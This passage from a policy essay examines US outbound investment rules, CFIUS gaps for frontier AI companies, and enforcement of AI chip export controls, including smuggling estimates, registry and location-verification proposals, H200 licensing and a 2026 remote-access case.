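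The new rule would also take into account where a company does most of its business, not only where it is formally headquartered. Rhodium Group connects this change to Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved its legal home to Singapore. Treasury had trouble justifying its review of the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus.

Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. This could mean that there were few such deals, that the rule scared investors off, or that some investors did not report their deals. Treasury says it has been watching for investments that may have been banned or that nobody reported. In 2022 Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease wrote that success should be judged by how far companies and investors moved critical technology work out of China, which the number of notifications can't measure. In *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments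 in Certain National Security Technologies* (2024), Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues asked Treasury to commit to regular public reporting on the program.

The program's budget looks small for what Treasury now proposes. Congress authorized up to $150 million, but Treasury had requested less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The proposal would add much of biotechnology to the program. Fixed bans take less staff time than individual reviews, but staff must still answer investors' questions and find violators.

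### The trouble with defining AI

The Biden administration's 2023 plan would have banned investment in Chinese developers of AI designed to be "exclusively used" for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. Kilcrease told the Senate that this would probably cover no developers. A model that analyzes satellite images for an army can also count cars in parking lots for a retailer, and a general-purpose language model has even more civilian uses. A developer could escape the ban by pointing to just one civilian use. She also thought it odd that the administration applied country-wide controls to AI chips but such a narrow test to AI companies.

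She proposed adding a threshold for the computing power used to train a system. More computing power generally produces a more capable model, and the threshold applies whatever the developer says the model is for. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the final rule bans investments involving AI systems that meet certain criteria for use or for training compute, and it requires notice of some others. This dealt with her main objection, since the ban could now cover a large general-purpose model with no military customer. Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues had already welcomed the draft rule's stronger AI definitions, though they suggested further changes.

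Treasury now wants to drop the thresholds and ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system." Rhodium Group says this is because the technology is moving too fast for one benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest. Compute thresholds do have this weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, and a fixed threshold gradually lets through more capable models.

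But the new definition has the opposite problem from the 2023 plan. Rhodium Group reads it as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots and self-driving cars. Investors would find the rule easier to understand, but it would no longer single out the riskiest deals, which was the first of the five principles. It also imposes bans without first collecting information. A threshold that Treasury updated every year would take more work but stay closer to the original design.

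### Blocking sanctions

In 2023 the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee opposed a new investment program and favored traditional sanctions, which are harsher. Under the strongest kind, blocking sanctions, the government freezes a company's assets and effectively cuts it off from the dollar-based financial system. Supporters point out that a ban on American investment leaves investors from other countries free to invest, whereas few international banks or funds would risk dealing with a company under blocking sanctions. Sanctions would also stop passive investment.

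Kilcrease agrees that blocking sanctions are powerful, which is why she wants to save them. CNAS research on a possible conflict with China found that US economic leverage was "modest, at best," overall and strongest in finance. Kilcrease argues that if Washington uses blocking sanctions now, China will work harder on payment systems that avoid the dollar, and the threat of sanctions will be weaker in a crisis over, say, Taiwan. She also doubts that allies would follow.

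Bauerle Danzman also objects that officials need substantial evidence that a company is a threat before they can sanction it, and that the company can sue. Officials will rarely have such evidence about a startup whose technology has no clear use yet, and early investments in such startups are the ones export controls miss.

The objection about evidence seems to me the stronger one as a reason not to build the program around sanctions.

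Kilcrease's worry about the dollar applies mostly to wide use of sanctions. Sanctioning a few well-documented military suppliers would give China little new reason to leave the dollar system, but sanctioning its leading AI and chip companies might give it much more.

### Acting without allies

A unilateral investment ban invites backfilling, as unilateral export controls do, and money crosses borders more easily than machines. American companies had $118 billion invested in China when *Sand in the Silicon* came out, mostly outside sensitive technology. Bauerle Danzman used figures from PitchBook, a database of private deals, to show that new US acquisitions, private equity and venture investments in China were worth only 30 percent as much in 2023 as in 2021. She attributes the decline to US policy and to Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies. The Treasury rule did not yet exist,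 so it could not have caused the decline directly, although investors may have anticipated it.

In the sensitive sectors she examined, almost all the American investment went into chips. Everything else, including the kinds of AI she counted, came to about $700 million in 2020. PitchBook misses unreported deals, and the figure predates the AI boom, but it suggests that the sums were modest.

Americans were nevertheless the main foreign investors in these sectors, and no other country supplied comparable amounts. A US ban is therefore more effective than the small totals suggest. Foreign officials told Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues that they had less need for such rules because they lack a large venture capital industry. If so, they also have fewer venture investors who could replace the Americans. The greater risk is from established foreign companies, which can bring industrial know-how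 when they build or expand operations in China. Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues suggested that allies start with these corporate investments, which are easier to track.

Chinese investors are a more immediate substitute. They were already the majority of investors in China's AI startups, according to Georgetown University research that Kilcrease cites. They can easily replace American money, but perhaps not the contacts and experience of a leading American venture firm. The case for the program depends on how much those contacts and that experience are worth, which nobody has measured well.

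### Foreign stakes in American AI companies

CFIUS screens investment in the other direction. The committee, which the Treasury secretary chairs, can negotiate conditions on a foreign investment in a US business or recommend that the president block it. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control. In 2018 Congress extended its authority to some smaller stakes that come with important rights, such as a board seat, but only in certain kinds of business. These include companies that work on "critical technologies," which the law defines mainly by reference to the export control lists.

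Kilcrease told the Senate that this definition left a gap. Export controls on AI mostly cover chips, and a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, may not design any. A Chinese investor could therefore buy a minority stake in such a company, with a seat on the board, and possibly stay outside the committee's jurisdiction. (Some AI companies may be covered for another reason, such as the sensitive personal data they hold.)

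The risk she describes could arise even if no technology leaves the country. Frontier models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop new toxins, and how well a company guards against this depends on its leaders, who decide how much testing to do, when to release a model and who may use it. A director who answers to a foreign government could influence those decisions without seeing the model's code.

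She proposed that Congress create a new category, "technologies controlled for investment purposes," separate from the export lists. CFIUS would have a year to define the category, using the White House list of critical and emerging technologies as a starting point. When reviewing these deals, the committee would consider both whether the investor might obtain the technology and how the investor might influence its use.

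That starting point is a weak part of the plan. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease themselves complained in 2022 that the AI entries on the White House list, such as "machine learning" and "deep learning," were too broad to guide investors. Thousands of American companies use machine learning, so without a narrower definition, CFIUS would face a large number of cases unrelated to frontier AI. It was already busy, having reviewed 286 full notices and 154 short declarations in 2022, about twice its caseload before the 2018 law.

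Kilcrease would limit the new authority to investors from competitor nations, partly to avoid discouraging investors from allied ones. This would reduce the number of reviews, but it would exclude a European company whose large operations in China might expose it to pressure from Beijing. CFIUS already worries about such indirect ties in the deals it can review. Kilcrease thinks CFIUS may be overextended in doing so and would rather have allied governments screen for those risks.

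## Enforcing AI chip controls: smuggling and licensed sales

BIS may be overextended too. Kilcrease told the Senate in January 2024 that the bureau's budget had grown from $101 million in 2012 to $191 million in 2023. Inflation accounts for about a third of that rise. A substantial part of the rest went to mandatory pay raises and to work other than export controls, such as a new program to regulate imports of information technology. License applications rose from 24,000–31,000 a year in the mid-2010s to nearly 40,000 in 2020. Rules covering foreign-made goods also created a need for more officers overseas.

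Only part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) budget goes to enforcement, about $55 million in 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025) in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and CNAS published the working paper with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. They report that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau's total budget was still $191 million in June 2025, when the White House was asking Congress for $313 million for fiscal 2026.

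### A registry for chips

Once a distributor has sold an AI chip abroad, BIS has no routine way to learn who owns it. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Fist and Grunewald, addressed this problem. Kilcrease told senators that CNAS researchers estimated a chip registry with random inspections would cost $10 million to $12 million, about a fifth of the enforcement budget.

An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk describes how a chip registry with random inspections would work. Sellers would register each controlled chip with BIS under the unique ID it receives at the factory, and report resales and any chips that were lost or destroyed. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the registered owners to show them, as BIS has long done with larger items such as lithography machines.

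Random checks cost little because a small sample can expose large-scale diversion. If a company has secretly resold a tenth of its chips, an inspector who asks to see 30 chosen at random has about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one missing. If the company has vanished by the time the inspector arrives, BIS would still learn which chips were gone and who had sold them. That would put pressure on sellers even if nobody recovered the chips.

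A registry also needs a clear rule about which chips belong in it. CNAS staff again recommended the registry in comments to BIS, but conceded that no definition can fully separate data center chips from consumer ones (CNAS, 2024).

### How many chips reached China in 2024

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

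The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and combines the values. Grunewald and Fist modeled two kinds of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed. In one, resellers supply China through shell companies in other countries. In the other, small cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and pass some of them on. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the resellers mattered, a 20 percent chance that both did, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

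For the resellers, the model multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150) by the chips each sells per month (17 to 1,000). The result depends mostly on the second range. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply average sales of about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of the range. Seventy vendors selling at that rate would sell only about 14,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month, give roughly 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median.

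Most of the 140,000 therefore depends on typical vendors selling nearly eight times the reported average. That is possible, since reporters have found single orders of 2,000 chips or more and the biggest smugglers have the most reason to hide. But Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that reporters are also more likely to notice big orders. They add that their method probably understates how hard smuggling is, because it starts from ways smuggling could succeed.

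Other evidence makes the low end look unlikely. The founder of a Chinese startup estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 chips, though some of the listings were probably fake. Singapore charged three people over servers worth $390 million. Chinese buyers also paid little more for smuggled chips than Americans paid for legal ones, and received them within weeks. The prices may be the best evidence that enforcement was weak, because effective enforcement would have made smuggled chips scarce and expensive.

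Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double what BIS spent enforcing all its controls that year. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the low prices they report, and profit is not the same as spending on evasion. But their general point holds even if the profits were much smaller, because a shell company costs a few thousand dollars to set up and can take investigators years to expose.

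### Six recommendations and what became of them

Grunewald and Fist attribute enforcement problems to the law as well as the budget. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so a company can reduce its legal risk by asking few questions about its customers. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof that a company knew about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

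| Recommendation | Who would act | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks on buyers and distributors | Chip companies | Partly required since January 2026, for licensed sales to China |
| Notification when controlled chips change owner or location | BIS | Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that BIS could issue under existing powers |
| Software that verifies a chip's location | Chip designers, BIS | Bills introduced in May 2025; Nvidia has reportedly developed the technology |
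| More help from intelligence agencies | Commerce and the intelligence agencies | An existing BIS unit mainly supports license reviews |
| Rewards and private lawsuits for people who expose violations | Congress | Senate bill on rewards introduced in April 2025 |
| A budget of $313 million | Congress | Requested by the White House for fiscal 2026 |

The notification rule is a scaled-down version of the registry. Anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled chips in three months would have to send BIS the serial numbers and the new owner's details if a foreign owner or location was involved. The threshold would spare small dealers the paperwork, but smugglers could stay below it by splitting orders among several companies.

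Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a four-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 400 kilometers. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The chip also has to prove its identity, so that another machine cannot answer for it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, points to working prototypes on Nvidia chips. It campaigns for the Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks. The test is less useful near China's borders, where the chip's possible locations may include Chinese territory.

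Grunewald and Fist model their whistleblower proposal on a Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. They would let foreigners claim rewards too, since most violations probably happen abroad. This seems to me the most promising of the six proposals, because employees and distributors may already know what six officers would need years to find out.

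They also argue that penalties on about 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the budget increase. That assumes BIS can collect the penalties. It fined Seagate, an American company, $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, but a shell company in Southeast Asia may have nothing to seize.

### The Supermicro indictment

Grunewald and Fist had named the server maker Supermicro, a large Nvidia customer, as a weak point in the supply chain. The company said it followed all US export requirements. In March 2026 the Justice Department indicted three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, for allegedly conspiring to export restricted servers to China. The servers were worth about $510 million, according to the Senate Banking Committee. That would buy about 10,000 chips at the $50,000 each that one Chinese buyer reportedly paid in 2024. Grunewald and Fist's low estimate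 for the number of chips smuggled in all of 2024 was also 10,000.

If true, these allegations would fit the theory that a few large operations account for much of the trade. They would also mean that the problem extended into an American company, where US investigators have far more power than they do abroad.

In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to consider suspending licenses for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that three people were accused in court records of conspiring to smuggle chips, one of a growing list of such cases.

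### Selling the H20 and the H200

While prosecutors pursued smugglers, the administration moved to license some chip sales to China. Nvidia's H20 is a less powerful chip that stayed within the 2023 limits, and the company reportedly shipped a million of them in 2024. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025. In August, it reportedly agreed to license sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called this "a dangerous misuse of export controls," according to New India Abroad's *U.S. lawmaker slams reported Nvidia, AMD China export arrangement*.

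The H20 is more useful for inference (running a finished model) than its rated speed suggests, because inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Grunewald and Fist assume that developers can use 80 percent of an H20's rated speed for inference but only 12 percent of an H100's. At those rates, a chip like the H20 would need only 15 percent of the H100's rated speed to match it at inference. The H20 is weaker at training new models, so allowing its sale while blocking the H100 held back training much more than inference.

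The H200 is a much bigger concession because it is good at both. On January 13, 2026, BIS issued a rule allowing case-by-case licenses for the H200 and similar chips. The next day, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The chips must pass through the United States for testing by an independent laboratory before they go to China, so the government can collect its share as an import tariff. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders, says this may be a way around the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

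The rule caps sales of each chip to China at half the number American customers have bought. Egan and Sanders estimate that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85 percent of them to US buyers, which would allow 850,000 for China. Including the AMD chip brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. They expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of only about 390,000 in 2026. That figure averages two quite different forecasts and could be too low if China obtains more high-bandwidth memory.

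Exporters must also certify that military-linked and blacklisted users will not get the chips. Egan and Sanders consider this almost unenforceable, because a buyer in China can pass chips on or rent them out. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba to screen their customers, but Chinese law requires those companies to help the military and security services. Egan and Sanders also cite Georgetown University research which found that, among companies that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military, nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

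Another condition is that sales to China must not delay American orders, though it does not protect customers in allied countries. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing process and packaging as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. The leading makers of high-bandwidth memory had also sold out for 2026. It is hard to see how an exporter could honestly certify that making more H200s would take nothing from American buyers.

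### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips also build their software around them and so stay dependent on US suppliers. They add that the revenue helps American companies pay for research, and that every Nvidia sale might otherwise have gone to Huawei. Developers' preferences give this case some support, since only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 used Chinese chips for training.

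In a separate essay for CNAS, Egan calls it an "illusion" that chip sales can trap China in the American technology ecosystem. Beijing's behavior supports her view. After the January rule, Chinese customs reportedly told its agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary." Lawfare describes China as both approving and limiting the imports. By rationing American chips to protect demand for Huawei's, Beijing can get the computing power it needs without letting its companies become dependent on American technology.

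Sales of American chips would not take much business from Huawei while a memory shortage limits its output. Chinese developers want more chips than Huawei can make, so American chips mostly add to the supply. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that, in the short term, H200 sales help Chinese companies overcome their shortage of computing power for training frontier models.

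Dependence would also take years to produce benefits, while the chips are useful as soon as they arrive. AI has progressed so quickly that computing power delivered this year may matter more than market share in 2030. The trade-off might have made sense if AI were advancing slowly.

Rapid progress also makes a fixed batch of older chips less important. Egan and Sanders note that US computing power has historically tripled every year, so the American lead would still grow if exports to China stayed at the January limit. They worry more about the precedent, since chipmakers will ask to sell Blackwell chips next and the administration can change the limit at any time.

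### Remote access and the November 2026 case

In November 2026, allegations that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China set off a larger political fight. Lawmakers called for investigations of the company, new export limits and closer oversight of the Commerce Department (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that the Singapore data center company Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to restrict remote access to advanced chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the case.

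Neither a registry nor location verification would have caught such an arrangement, because the chip stays with its registered owner, in the country where it is supposed to be, while the customer in China uses it remotely. To enforce the new rule, officials have to find out who is behind a cloud account, and shell companies can hide renters as well as buyers of chips. But a provider can cut off a customer who rents, which is impossible once the chips are in China. It would therefore be odd to police rentals abroad strictly while licensing hundreds of thousands of H200s for delivery to China, where American officials have even less chance of learning who uses them.

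Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, answered questions from two House committees on December 1 and testified before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Senators wanted to know how Nvidia's chips might have reached China and how many had. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examined the questions the hearing left unanswered. A notification rule like the one Grunewald and Fist drafted would at least have given investigators serial numbers and a last known owner for large shipments. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain with Congress over new limits.
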